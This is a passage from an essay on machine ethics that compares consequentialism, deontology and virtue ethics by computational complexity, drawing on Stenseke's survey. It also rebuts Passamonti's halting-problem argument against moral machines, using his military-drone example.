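*On the Computational Complexity of Action Evaluations* (Reynolds, 2005) seems to be the earliest attempt to compare ethical theories by their complexity. Reynolds found that consequentialism and deontology, the family of theories based on duties and rules, are equally complex, and that evaluating actions is easier for hedonism than for either. In 2020 Felix Lindner, Robert Mattmüller and Bernhard Nebel studied whole plans of action instead. They found that a program can check a plan against deontological rules in linear time, while checking it by utilitarian standards is PSPACE-complete. Stenseke and Balkenius take the conflict between these results as a sign that the subject is poorly understood. The two analyses also formalize the theories differently, so neither measures the complexity of deontology itself.

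Stenseke's own survey covers far more problems. It treats each family of theories as a source of computational tasks.

| Family | Main task | An easy version | A hard version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consequentialism | Find the act or plan with the best outcome | Choose one act from a list | Choose the best combination of acts |
| Deontology | Follow the right rules | Look up a stored rule | Reason in a rich logic of obligations |
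| Virtue ethics | Learn good character from experience | Learn from a few hundred clear examples | Find the best rule when some examples are wrong |

For consequentialists, the first difficulty is that the number of possible plans grows rapidly with the number of possible acts. Ten possible acts allow 1,023 plans, or about 9.9 million if the order of the acts matters. The problem gets harder when circumstances change. Stenseke gives the example of a kindergarten manager with more children than babysitters, who has to keep deciding which children to watch while the others misbehave. In the general form of this problem, it is PSPACE-hard even to tell whether the best policy achieves anything, which also rules out good approximations.

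To use a rule like "in situation X, do Y", a program has to recognize situation X, and someone has to have found the right rule. Rules seem simpler because the program can then look up what to do almost instantly. Programs that reason about obligations also need a logic to express them. Checking consistency is undecidable in one such logic, which combines obligations with claims about what people bring about. It is tractable in another, but that logic can express much less.

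Stenseke treats virtue ethics as a problem of learning. Suppose someone learns to recognize courage from examples, and one of a million possible rules classifies every case correctly. A standard formula for the number of examples she needs is

n = (1/ε) × ln(H/δ)

where H is the number of possible rules, ε is the error rate she will accept, and δ is the acceptable chance of doing worse. With both set to 5%, about 340 examples are enough. A billion possible rules would require only about 475. The harder part is finding a rule that fits the examples, which is NP-hard for some kinds of rules. Someone also has to label the examples correctly, and people disagree about what courage is.

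Stenseke also cites the "no free lunch" theorem, which shows that no learning method does well in every possible world. Suppose a program predicts whether each of three days will be sunny or rainy. Any method gets all three days right in one of the eight possible sequences of weather and all three wrong in another. If the eight sequences are equally likely, every method is right half the time on average. This limit applies to learning in a world without patterns, but people's behaviour has many patterns.

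Stenseke concludes from these results that perfect moral machines are impossible. This is true of a machine that has to handle every case quickly, if P ≠ NP and no physical computer is vastly faster than an ordinary one. It may not be true of a machine that only has to handle the moral problems it would actually meet. Stenseke argues that real problems are at least as hard as the formal ones because they contain at least as much information. But extra information can make a problem easier. Choosing the best combination of 30 acts requires about a billion evaluations if any act can affect the value of any other. If the acts fall into ten groups of three, and acts in different groups don't affect each other, 80 evaluations are enough.

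A machine might not have to find the best answer. On many deontological theories, people only have to avoid wrongdoing, and an acceptable act can be easy to find even when the best one isn't. Stenseke sets this possibility aside, mainly because it is hard to say how far from the best an acceptable answer can be. But these theories permit any act that violates no duty, however far it is from the best. The same results would also show that perfect moral people are impossible, which few would find surprising. Stenseke's practical advice, to aim for the best that limited resources allow, doesn't depend on the stronger conclusion.

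### The halting problem

Another argument against moral machines relies on undecidability. *Why Machines Can't Be Moral* (Passamonti, 2024) considers machines that learn moral principles from examples of human behaviour. In one example, a military drone is about to bomb enemy aircraft when civilians gather near the target. It must reconsider the strike in light of its orders, the risk to civilians and international law. If its calculations never end, it will carry out the strike by default. Turing's theorem on the halting problem implies that no "Moral Checking Machine" can tell in every case whether such a program will reach a decision. Passamonti concludes that these machines can't be moral agents, because a moral agent must be able to decide in all circumstances.

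Turing's theorem doesn't support this conclusion. It rules out a single method for determining whether any given program halts, but the drone runs one particular program, and it is often easy to prove that a particular program halts. For example, a neural network with a fixed number of layers stops after a fixed number of operations, however mysterious its principles are. Engineers could also add a timer that cancels the strike if the drone hasn't decided within two seconds. The drone would then always reach an outcome, and a slow calculation would no longer lead to anyone's death.

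Passamonti also requires a moral agent to decide in time. Whether a program will halt within two seconds is decidable, since another program can simulate the steps it would run in that time and check whether it halts. The simulation may be too slow to help during a mission, but that is a practical problem rather than a case of undecidability.

The theorem also does not show that any particular moral question, such as whether the drone should strike now, is undecidable, because a single fixed answer is always computable. Passamonti accepts that the drone may be able to compute many of its decisions, and objects only that nobody can be certain of this in advance.

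The comparison with people is the weakest part of the argument. Passamonti claims that a human operator "would always decide on a new action" but gives no evidence for this, and people do freeze in emergencies. If human reasoning is computable, Turing's theorem applies to people as much as to drones, and no program can predict for every possible reasoner whether she will make up her mind. If human reasoning isn't computable, that would be an important difference between people and machines, but Passamonti would need to argue for it, and instead assumes that moral reasoning can take the form of an algorithm.

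The example still shows designers that a machine can do harm while it is undecided, so its default action matters. Undecidability is a more serious problem for idealized reflection, which may have no deadline and may never settle. A time limit would help with Nora's extrapolated self as it does with the drone, but someone would have to justify the choice of limit.
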